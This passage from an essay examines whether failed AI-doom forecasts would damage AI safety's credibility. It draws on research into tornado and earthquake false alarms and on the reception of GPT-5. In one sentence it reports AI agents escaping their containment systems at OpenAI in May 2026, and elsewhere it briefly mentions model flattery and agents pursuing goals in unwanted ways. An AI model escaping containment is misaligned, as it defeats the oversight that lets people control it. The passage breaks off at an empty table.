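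algon33, in *The doomers were right*, a blog post from 2025, goes further and argues that many of the mocked warnings came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, coffee houses did breed revolution, and books did make people worse at memorising poems. But algon33 concedes that the benefits of these changes outweighed the harms. This helps the sceptics, who can accept that AI will do some damage and still expect it to be worth having.

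A systematic list of past alarms would be much better evidence than the coffee example. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tried to make one in *The Global Warming Alarm*. They collected 71 proposed parallels to the alarm over man-made climate change. They kept the 26 in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed forecasts of catastrophe and people had called for strong action. They judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. However, they were looking for parallels to an "alarm", a word that suggests an overreaction. A forecast can also be inaccurate because governments acted on it.

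*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, is a chapter in a European Environment Agency report that covers 88 supposed false alarms. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, the report identifies only four clear false alarms. Irish Environment lists these as US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In about 30 of the other cases, the evidence showed a real risk, which leaves more than 50 in neither group.

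A critic writing for the Cambridge Network objected that the report defined false alarms too narrowly. A case counted only if regulators had acted and the authors judged that there was high confidence the risk was low. An alarm that campaigners raised and governments ignored could never count as false. The objection is fair, and it shows why neither list can give a reliable rate of false alarms.

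Even if Green and Armstrong's count is right, what it implies depends on how confident the forecasters were. Suppose the 26 disasters were independent. If each had a 50% chance, at least one would almost certainly have happened. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of none happening would be about 6% (0.9²⁶), and at 5% each it would be about 26%. So the list is strong evidence against people who say disaster is probable, and much weaker evidence against people who say it is unlikely but worth preventing. Irving's 50% chance that AI kills everyone is the first kind of claim, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" is closer to the second.

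### Nobody could see an extinction forecast come true

Nobody would survive to credit a correct extinction forecast, so the passing of time can only lower trust in the forecasters. That trust should fall only slightly if they gave extinction a low probability. Suppose an observer is split evenly between a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a forecast of no chance. If the ten years pass safely, her trust in the 10% forecast should fall from 50% to 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9). With a 99% forecast, it should fall from 50% to about 1%.

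Some people even argue that survival is no evidence at all that the risk was low, because anyone who can look back must have survived, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. But if the argument had no limits, survival wouldn't count against a prophet who said every year for fifty years that the world had a 99% chance of ending that year, and hardly anyone would accept that.

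Forecasters of extinction can still earn trust by correctly predicting smaller events, such as AI agents escaping from the systems meant to contain them, as some did at OpenAI in May 2026. These correct predictions are useful, but they don't show that an escape is likely to lead to extinction.

### Do the people giving warnings have something to gain?

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* that money and social pressure encourage people to claim that AGI is near. If she is right, a prediction of near-term AGI is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people would have made it regardless of what they knew.

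Observers should discount a forecast for the forecaster's motives when it comes out. An observer who treats a stated 30% as 15% for this reason should lower her trust only from 50% to 47% after a miss. If she believed the full 30% until the date passed, she has more reason to be disappointed, but the forecaster already had those motives when making the forecast.

Six days after Taylor's essay, Scott Alexander published *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). He argued that accusations of bias in general rarely settle anything because anyone can find a bias on either side. People might support a moon colony because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike technology. The people with the most at stake are often also the best informed. In a debate about teachers' pay, a teacher has more to gain than a plumber but probably knows more about teaching. Similarly, employees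 of AI companies can make money from excitement about AI, but they have also seen systems that outsiders haven't.

Alexander thinks it is fair to bring up a bias if the listener doesn't know about it, if someone has measured it, or if a less biased source is available. It is already well known that AI companies benefit from bold forecasts. But Todd has roughly measured the bias in company leaders' short-term forecasts, so people can allow for a delay of up to a year instead of discarding the forecast.

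A less biased source is hard to find. Superforecasters mostly have no stake in AI, but they have badly underestimated its progress. People may also have motives to play down the danger. Grace suspects that some who see real risks from AI are scared to say so, because a false alarm would embarrass them and damage the movement. If many people keep quiet for this reason, the public hears too few warnings, even if some of those it hears are exaggerated.

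## What happened to trust after other failed warnings?

Nobody has measured how much trust a false alarm about AI destroys, but researchers have studied false alarms about tornadoes, earthquakes and epidemics. These usually damage trust less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, yet many Americans still take shelter. After the business consultant Iben Browning's earthquake forecast failed in 1990, fewer people in the region thought an earthquake very likely. But the scientist who had vouched for Browning seems to have suffered more than the many who had contradicted him.

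### Icy roads and tornadoes

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested for the cry wolf effect in a laboratory. Their 354 participants repeatedly saw an overnight temperature forecast and decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting had a cost, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A decision aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salting on nights that stayed above freezing.

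In an experiment with forecasts of freezing, participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference, but participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the press release about the experiment, describes the cry-wolf effect as significant but moderate.

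The best evidence from outside the laboratory is about tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado follows) was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal.

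That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked 804 people what they had done, interviewing them by telephone within about a month of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. They estimated that a ratio 20 percentage points higher cuts the odds of taking action by about a third, so someone with a 60% chance of acting would have a 50% chance instead.

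The researchers rightly urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the households they tried to recruit took part. The study also covered only 17 counties, so the false-alarm ratio could take at most 17 values, and the counties differed in many other ways.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no cry-wolf effect in four surveys of the southeastern United States with 4,162 participants in total. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were actually more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more care. Most of the earlier hurricane and flood studies that Trainor and colleagues review found no cry-wolf effect either.

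If the effect exists, each false alarm must do very little harm. Suppose each one reduced people's willingness to heed the next warning by 5%. After 20 false alarms, only 36% of that willingness would be left (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Some Oklahoma counties have had many more than 20 false tornado warnings, and plenty of people there still go to their shelters. Either the loss per false alarm is well below 5%, or warnings that come true restore some of the lost willingness.

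People also ignore warnings for reasons unrelated to false alarms. LeClerc (2014) notes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". Evacuating is a sure loss, while staying may lead to no loss, and people often prefer a gamble to a sure loss. So if governments ignore warnings about AI after a failed prediction, the failure won't necessarily be the reason.

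### Why people don't notice most false alarms

Nearly two-thirds of the people whom Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false tornado alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, where 1 meant "never". In most of those areas, more than half the warnings had been false alarms. Lim and colleagues also found that people overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and that their estimates did not correlate with the warnings' actual accuracy.

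People may not realize that a tornado warning was a false alarm, partly because the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, doesn't announce it afterwards. The Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the stated time. Someone who saw a black sky and a funnel cloud, or heard about damage one county over, might reasonably think such a warning was correct.

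People disagree about what counts as a false tornado alarm. When interviewers asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied. About 7% were thinking of siren tests and malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. People who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may have made them more forgiving, or they may have trusted the forecasters because they had noticed few mistakes. Most of the interviews followed real tornadoes, which probably also made people view the forecasters more favorably.

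It is puzzling that a ratio people don't notice could affect what they do. The county differences may have some other cause, but people can also learn from experience without keeping count. LeClerc describes a "description-experience gap" in decision research: people tend to give a rare event too much weight when told its probability, but their sense of the risk falls when they live through many occasions when it could have happened but didn't. On this account, a run of quiet years could make people less worried about AI even if they thought no worse of those who had warned them.

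### The earthquake forecast for 3 December 1990

Browning had a doctorate in zoology and sold climate forecasts to businesses. He believed that the pull of the sun and moon on the earth's crust could set off an earthquake where the rock was already under great stress, and that this pull would be unusually strong around 3 December 1990. He gave a 50% chance of it triggering a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake in the New Madrid seismic zone, which runs through Missouri and neighbouring states.

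The New Madrid seismic zone did pose a long-term danger. Three enormous earthquakes struck it in the winter of 1811–12, and seismologists in 1990 thought there was about an even chance of one of magnitude 6 or more within the next 15 to 30 years. But they rejected Browning's date, putting the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any particular two-day period at about 1 in 60,000. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) point out in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* that the tidal force that December would be less than 1% stronger than a peak in 1982 and slightly weaker than one in 1964. No significant earthquake had happened on either of those earlier days.

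The forecast spread because Browning seemed to have a record of successful predictions. In November 1989 a Memphis newspaper reported that he had correctly predicted the previous month's earthquake near San Francisco. A recording later showed he had said only that several large earthquakes would probably occur around the world at about that time, and perhaps one or two volcanic eruptions.

Browning also had the support of one scientist, David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. In June 1990, Stewart wrote a 13-page memo vouching for Browning's record. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch used it for an article headlined "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", and news agencies distributed the story. Stewart insisted that he was only asking for a fair hearing, not endorsing the forecast, but his support let reporters present the matter as a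 debate between two schools of science.

Most seismologists hoped the story would go away. The national council that evaluates earthquake predictions at first declined to review Browning's, as it had declined to review most of the 300 or so others it had received since 1977. On 26 September a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the region and seemed to support his prediction. The council issued a thorough rebuttal on 18 October, nearly five months after officials in the region had asked for an evaluation. Schools kept announcing closures at an increasing rate.

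Scientists told reporters that nobody can predict earthquakes but that a damaging one is always possible, and people took the second half to mean that Browning might be right. Many emergency officials avoided taking sides because the scare was useful to them. The director of public safety in Sikeston, Missouri, said that even if Browning was wrong he was "doing a great service", since people were finally listening. Agencies handed out huge numbers of leaflets on surviving an earthquake, and most of the leaflets didn't mention that seismologists rejected the forecast.

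*How the media covered the "earthquake"* (Weathers, 1991) describes how headlines prompted public reactions, which then became headlines themselves. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their insurance. Schools closed in several states, and the National Guard held drills. In New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people, one restaurant was selling "quakeburgers", and by 2 December more than 30 television and radio trucks with satellite dishes had parked in the town.

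Then nothing happened. There wasn't an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

### Did the concern outlast the miss?

According to Grantome (1992), a database of research grants, the sociologist John Farley began surveying the region six weeks before the predicted date and continued for more than two years after it. He did this partly to find out how a failed forecast affects people's readiness for a real danger.

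The Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998) reports that 51% of the 582 people Farley surveyed in October 1990 thought it "very likely" that an earthquake would strike within 10 to 15 years. When he asked again in February 1991, only 34.6% thought so. In May 1993, fewer than 11% of people in the St. Louis area were "very concerned" about the risk, compared with 20% in Cape Girardeau and about a quarter in Sikeston.

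The drop looks like a cry-wolf effect, since the forecast's failure gave no information about earthquake risk over the following 10 to 15 years. But the October survey was taken at the height of the scare and within weeks of the September tremor. Nobody had asked the same question before Browning became famous, so 34.6% may have been higher or lower than the normal level. The 1993 figures don't settle this, because being very concerned about an earthquake isn't the same as thinking one very likely. Farley also found that newspapers almost stopped writing about earthquakes after December 1990, and that alone may have made people lose interest.

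Local officials said that people had stopped storing food and let their emergency kits deteriorate. In Nieland's *Unprepared are on shaky ground*, a county official says that many people quickly got over the scare and let their guard down. Applications to State Farm for earthquake insurance in Missouri fell from about 2,000 a day to about 50, but the drop shows little about trust, since people who wanted cover before 3 December had already bought it.

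Public institutions' rules and routines stayed in place after the prediction failed, while measures that depended on each family's alarm faded within a few years. By 1998, new schools in the region had to meet earthquake standards, state law required drills in schools in high-risk areas, and officials said cities and counties were better prepared than in 1990. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the 1989 California earthquake had already sped up planning in the Midwest.

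### Who lost standing

The failure of Browning's 50% forecast alone shouldn't have ruined his credibility. An observer evenly split between Browning and the seismologists should still have given him about a 33% chance of being right after 3 December (0.25 ÷ 0.75). But he had also forecast earthquakes in Tokyo and California, and Stewart's memo gave an 87% chance that at least one of the three would happen. When none did, the observer's trust in him should have fallen to about 12%. Browning was also "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere in a band of latitudes that includes most of the United States, Europe and China, which left him no excuse. He kept working and recorded another video interview before he died of a heart attack in July 1991.

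Stewart gave up the directorship of his centre soon after the predicted date passed, though he kept his teaching job. The failed prediction contributed to his troubles, but so did two newspapers' revelation in October that he had promoted a psychic's prediction of a North Carolina earthquake in the 1970s. An editorial in the local Southeast Missourian, *Browning, Stewart took us for ride with quake forecast*, said his association with Browning had hurt him, his centre and the university. It also blamed the newspaper itself for trusting Stewart's word, and the seismologists for not speaking up sooner. The centre recovered, and by 1998 its staff were giving about a hundred talks a year.

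Seismologists had been right, and there is little sign that the episode harmed them much. One told Martello, in *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions*, that many of them were furious with the press. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that after a predicted earthquake failed to arrive, some people thought news reports about it less believable than before, some thought them more believable, and others didn't change their minds.

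Spence and colleagues had the impression that people around Memphis were calmer than people elsewhere, and they credit Memphis State University for this because it sent out a rebuttal with its leaflets. They call this impression subjective, and one of them directed the university's earthquake centre. Weathers, who was also in Memphis, remembers cancelled charity events, supermarkets without bottled water and children with nightmares.

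Seismologists' own predictions hurt their field more than Browning's did. An essay on the US Geological Survey's website calls his case "annoying" but says the "really serious cases" involve scientists. The best-known official forecast gave about a 95% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake near Parkfield, California, by 1993, but the earthquake came in 2004. In Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors*, the chair of the national evaluation council says the field "got burned enough back in the 70s and 80s" that nobody now wants to sound too optimistic about prediction. According to The Scientist's *Earthquake Prediction*, federal support moved from predicting earthquakes towards reducing the damage they do. So the field lost money for forecasting, but the government still treated earthquakes as a danger.

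### When the danger was real, or people fixed it

The 2009 swine flu pandemic killed a great many people worldwide but was milder than many governments had feared. Countries had millions of unused vaccine doses left over, and in 2010 a Council of Europe inquiry accused the World Health Organization and others of causing unjustified fear. Adrian Bangerter and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 2,400 people in Switzerland in spring 2009 and surveyed them again a year later. Among the 602 who answered both times, trust had fallen in almost every institution, including those that had little to do with the decision to raise the alarm.

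This is some of the most direct evidence that an apparent overreaction can lower trust broadly. But there was no comparison group that lived through the same year without a pandemic. Many respondents also worried about the vaccine's side effects, so they may have been objecting to the vaccine more than to the warning. And trust in institutions often rises when a crisis begins, so some later decline was likely whatever happened next.

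The warning about the millennium bug, or Y2K, had a fixed deadline. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would fail when 99 became 00. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious problems. Many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. Yet some of the faults that engineers missed did cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

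The sceptics had a reasonable argument too. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also got through the night without much trouble. That suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, though these countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that others had made to shared software. With Y2K, anyone who doubted the danger could inspect the faulty code. If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, safety advocates will have no such concrete evidence that the danger was real.

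### Committed believers

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They wrote that when neither came, the most committed members believed more firmly and began to seek converts. People have since cited the book as proof that failed prophecies strengthen a movement.

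In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a study of Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* were false. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and most of it fell apart soon after. The researchers had also interfered, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority within the group. One small group was always weak evidence about movements in general, and this one now gives little reason to expect that safety advocates would become more committed to their beliefs after a missed date. David Krueger's fear that people would feel their whole worldview had been falsified fits Kelly's account better.

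### How AI differs

Tornado forecasters issue many warnings, some of which come true within the hour. People who warn of an AI catastrophe can't build a similar record on their main claim. The research on tornado warnings may therefore underestimate the damage from a missed AGI date, because its subjects had seen some warnings come true.

False alarms about tornadoes also go mostly unnoticed, and no organisation has much reason to remind people of them. Failed AI predictions are likely to get more attention, because Gary Marcus and the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions already collect them and companies that want less regulation would find them useful.

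Browning's forecast is closer to the AI case, since it attached a dubious date to a danger that experts took seriously. But nearly all the experts had rejected his date beforehand, so when it failed, people could go back to trusting them. Some of the most prominent AI forecasts come from people at the centre of the field, such as Paul Christiano, and a miss by them would be more like the failed Parkfield forecast than like Browning's. The damage could be limited if the public turned to researchers who also worry about AI but never accepted the 2027 date.

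Much would then depend on what those rivals want. The seismologists who dismissed Browning still wanted stronger buildings and school drills, so his failure gave nobody with authority a reason to oppose them. Marcus similarly rejects the short timelines but wants more work on AI safety. But many other critics of the dates also think the precautions are a mistake, and a missed date would help them argue against both.

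## What happened to AI safety's credibility after GPT-5?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it disappointed many people, and some officials and journalists took it as proof that the warnings about AGI had been wrong. The episode is the closest precedent so far for the damage that safety advocates fear, even though hardly anyone had predicted AGI by that date. The view that AI progress had stalled was strong for about four months and lingered in Washington for longer. It seems to have changed how people talked much more than policy. Better models ended that view, and by June 2026 the Trump administration was restricting AI models over security fears.

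### A bad launch

Sam Altman had raised expectations for GPT-5 very high by saying that it scared him and comparing it to having a PhD adviser on any topic. The name raised expectations further, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been startlingly better than the model before.

GPT-5 was a family of models, with software called a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons before it answers. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the router failed immediately. OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice and had to restore them for paying customers. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back one of them, GPT-4o, whose flattery some users missed.

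Many people judged GPT-5 by its weakest version. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, compares this with January 2025, when many Americans concluded that China had caught up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a good but not leading model. He thinks people overrated DeepSeek's model because of its smooth app and a misleading story about cost, and underrated GPT-5 because of its clumsy release and grand name.

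### What the test results showed

GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 but a small one on the models released just before it. The best long-run comparison uses METR's time horizons at a 50% success rate. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, lists these as nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. The table uses Epoch AI's ratios, which are slightly different.

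| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |
| Growth in time horizon | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Implied doubling time | 6.6 months | 6.2 months |

GPT-5 came after a shorter gap, and the horizon doubled slightly faster than before, though Lovely thought the smaller multiple suggested a relative slowdown.

Some of the press coverage relied on tests that could no longer show much progress. New Scientist reported that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the previous one on many benchmarks. When Lovely asked which ones, the reporter named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, so GPT-5 could not have gained more than 14 points. The other was a programming test on which GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5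 solved 65%. (OpenAI's own launch announcement (2025) gives 74.9%.)

People who compared GPT-5 with o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April, saw much less improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, puts GPT-4 at about 126, o3 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150. The three-point gain from o3 to GPT-5 took under four months, which is roughly the same pace as the 24-point gain over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about 0.8 points a month. The scores have error margins of several points, so this doesn't prove that progress was perfectly steady, but it does show that nobody could have detected a stall from GPT-5 alone.

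OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and little else of note between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its rivals also released strong models. So people had already got used to most of the improvement by the time GPT-5 came out.

### From a disappointing product to a plateau

Within two weeks of GPT-5's release, the New Yorker had published "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" and the Financial Times had run an article on whether AI was "hitting a wall". The New Yorker article made a serious technical argument, which Newport, its author, summarises in a blog post, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He explains that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their gains to pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. When larger models stopped bringing such large gains, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model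 for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and he concludes that post-training will produce better products but not more great leaps.

He was probably right that pretraining was yielding smaller gains, but he was wrong to assume that post-training would be a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which depend heavily on post-training.

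Some of the reporting was careless. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on "abstract ideas like AGI". It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper restored the sentence after he complained, but by then most readers had probably seen the shorter version.

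This narrative spread quickly among people who work on policy. Dave Kasten, a safety advocate in Washington, wrote that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Some of them may have been the half-persuaded people whose trust the AI safety field can lose.

Company leaders also backed away from the term AGI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, noted that Altman was now calling AGI "not a super-useful term", though he had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build it. In April, Eric Schmidt had predicted AGI within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Both men had helped create the expectations that GPT-5 failed to meet, but much of the criticism fell on the "doomers".

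The damage wasn't uniform, though. On 21 August, The Atlantic published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), and in the subtitle it described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss".

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

The most influential attack came two days after the launch from David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a "godlike superintelligence". He argued that instead the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising. He added that AI still couldn't set its own objectives and needed people to prompt it and check its work. Lichtenberg (2025), in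 *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, reported that the post was widely discussed.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it in a Marginal Revolution post, *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was "quite pleased" with GPT-5, but thought it counted against the extreme scenarios for AI, whether destructive or utopian. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who later objected to the title of *AI 2027*, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

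Sacks had his facts mostly right. When GPT-5 came out, the best models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic were within about six points of each other on Epoch's index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on that index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with each leader typically staying on top for about seven weeks.

But similar scores don't mean slow progress. The companies began overtaking each other at about the time that they all started progressing faster. Similar scores also don't rule out a later takeoff. A takeoff is supposed to begin when AI can do most of the work of AI research, and nobody thought it could in August 2025. Until then, believers and sceptics would both expect rival companies to stay close. Afterwards, a small lead could become a large one. If AI made research ten times faster, a company three months ahead could make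 what used to be thirty months of progress in the time its nearest rival took to reach the leader's starting point.

Sacks's argument is stronger against the older idea that one project would suddenly pull ahead while the world had barely noticed AI. Years of gradual, public competition make that less likely. He also admitted that the situation could change, but people who repeated his headline tended to leave that out.

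The table gives a rough judgement of how much each piece of evidence should have counted at the time.

| Evidence | Against AGI by the end of 2027 | Against a later fast takeoff | Against the danger itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 was only a little better than o3 | Some | Very little | None |
| The leading models had similar scores | Very little | Weak | None |
| Companies kept overtaking each other | Very little | Weak | None |
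| AI needed prompting and checking | Some | Very little | Some, if it lasted |

Only the last item has much to do with whether advanced AI would be dangerous. An AI that did nothing without constant supervision would be fairly safe. But an agent can cause harm without choosing its own objective, by pursuing the one it was given in ways nobody wanted. Having five companies with equally capable systems doesn't make any of them easier to control. It prevents a monopoly, the outcome Sacks feared most, but it also gives each company a reason to hurry.

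### How near was "not imminent"?

Mowshowitz replied to Krishnan and other critics in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He accepted Krishnan's claim if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but thought it was wrong for any longer period that mattered to policy. He compared the claim to hearing a warning of a great-power war in 1906 and declaring in 1911 that the danger had passed.

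Mowshowitz also found that Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics, expected AGI fairly soon. In September 2025 Marcus published an essay in the New York Times with a headline calling imminent superintelligence a "fever dream". He wrote that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote" and asked for a rethink of government policy. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked on X about AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus answered that they might agree on 8 to 15, or roughly 2033 to 2040. Mowshowitz called this a highly reasonable view and a startlingly short time to prepare. The essay didn't include that estimate, so someone who read only the essay could easily have concluded that AGI was many decades away.

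Mowshowitz made his own mistake when he accused Marcus of quietly moving the deadline, arguing that "by 2027" means before 2027 begins. A commenter replied that GPT-5 and two rival models all interpreted it as by the end of that year, so the phrase is ambiguous at best. Marcus and Mowshowitz had both followed the subject closely for years, yet they couldn't agree on when the prediction would fail.

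The most useful response came from Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher who works on the danger of AI escaping human control, and who did change his mind. In Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it only from 50% to 45%.

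Greenblatt thought progress had sped up. He estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. But he had thought AI might advance much faster than that, perhaps reaching eight-hour tasks by August, and it hadn't. He later explained in a comment that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5", which had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year.

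So a well-informed and worried researcher roughly halved his odds of a very early date but barely changed his view of the next eight years, which is far from being "proven wrong". In hindsight, even this modest revision looks too large, because he expected fairly steady progress for a year or two, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress sped up sharply that October.

Other safety advocates simply kept their views. Lovely interviewed some of them for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which opens by calling the moment "a weird time to be an AI doomer". Those still worried included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

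### Did talk of imminent AGI help the companies?

Marcus and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, make a different accusation, that talk of imminent AGI did harm because people believed it.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, written before GPT-5 came out, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, the claim that AGI will soon solve climate change can be used to dismiss concerns about data centres' energy use. The institute argues that warnings of extinction have a similar effect, because they make flawed products look all-powerful and encourage the United States to race China. It also cites a survey of AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

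Marcus expanded on the charge in early 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Marcus says Dario Amodei refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that kill without human supervision, and Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suspects that years of hearing how AI would change the world had made the government eager to have it. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception".

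Mock's claim is too strong, since worried forecasters predicted 2025 quite accurately. The claim about influence is more plausible, because OpenAI did use the promise of AGI to raise billions of dollars. But autumn 2025 offers a partial test. If talk of imminent AGI was sustaining the boom, the boom should have weakened when that talk became less popular. Mowshowitz noted that AI shares didn't fall when GPT-5 came out and that the companies' valuations kept rising. Investors apparently had other reasons to invest in AI, and the White House kept describing a race with China, though now mainly for market share. Marcus's argument also depends partly on AI companies having failed to deliver, which was easier to maintain before AI began solving famous math problems.

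Max Tegmark accused the companies of nearly the opposite. He told Goldman that Altman was playing down AGI to avoid regulation, and that it was smarter for companies to "talk about AGI in private with their investors". Both accusations could be true, because a company can gain from exciting investors and from reassuring lawmakers. One of Mowshowitz's readers wrote, more cynically, that businesspeople say AGI is near when they want to invest in software and far off when they want to sell hardware.

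### What happened to policy?

Lovely thought the plateau narrative was already having consequences in Washington. He pointed out that soon after Sacks's post, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The Financial Times also quoted a think-tank researcher who attributed the administration's efforts to spread American AI abroad to a change in beliefs about how likely a fast takeoff was.

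The timing doesn't support this well. Nvidia had announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5, that the government had promised to license the H20. The administration had rescinded President Biden's main AI order in January 2025 and agreed to supply advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates in May. Mowshowitz, who disliked all these decisions, wrote that "causation doesn't run backwards in time". He regarded GPT-5 as a new talking point for people who had already made up their minds.

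The fight over state AI laws also began before GPT-5. Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The claim that AI progress had plateaued may have made that order easier to defend, but the order's supporters had wanted something like it before GPT-5 came out.

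California moved in the other direction in September 2025, when the narrative was near its height. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December. Such bills should have failed if AI safety had lost its credibility generally, but their sponsors had also weakened them to win support, and might have secured stronger laws without the talk of a plateau.

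The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models started to apply on 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out. In November the European Commission proposed delaying another part of its AI Act, which covers "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications. The reasons were that dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause in July and that the technical standards businesses needed were late, neither of which has much to do with AGI.

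| Decision | Direction | What came before GPT-5 | Likely effect of the plateau narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
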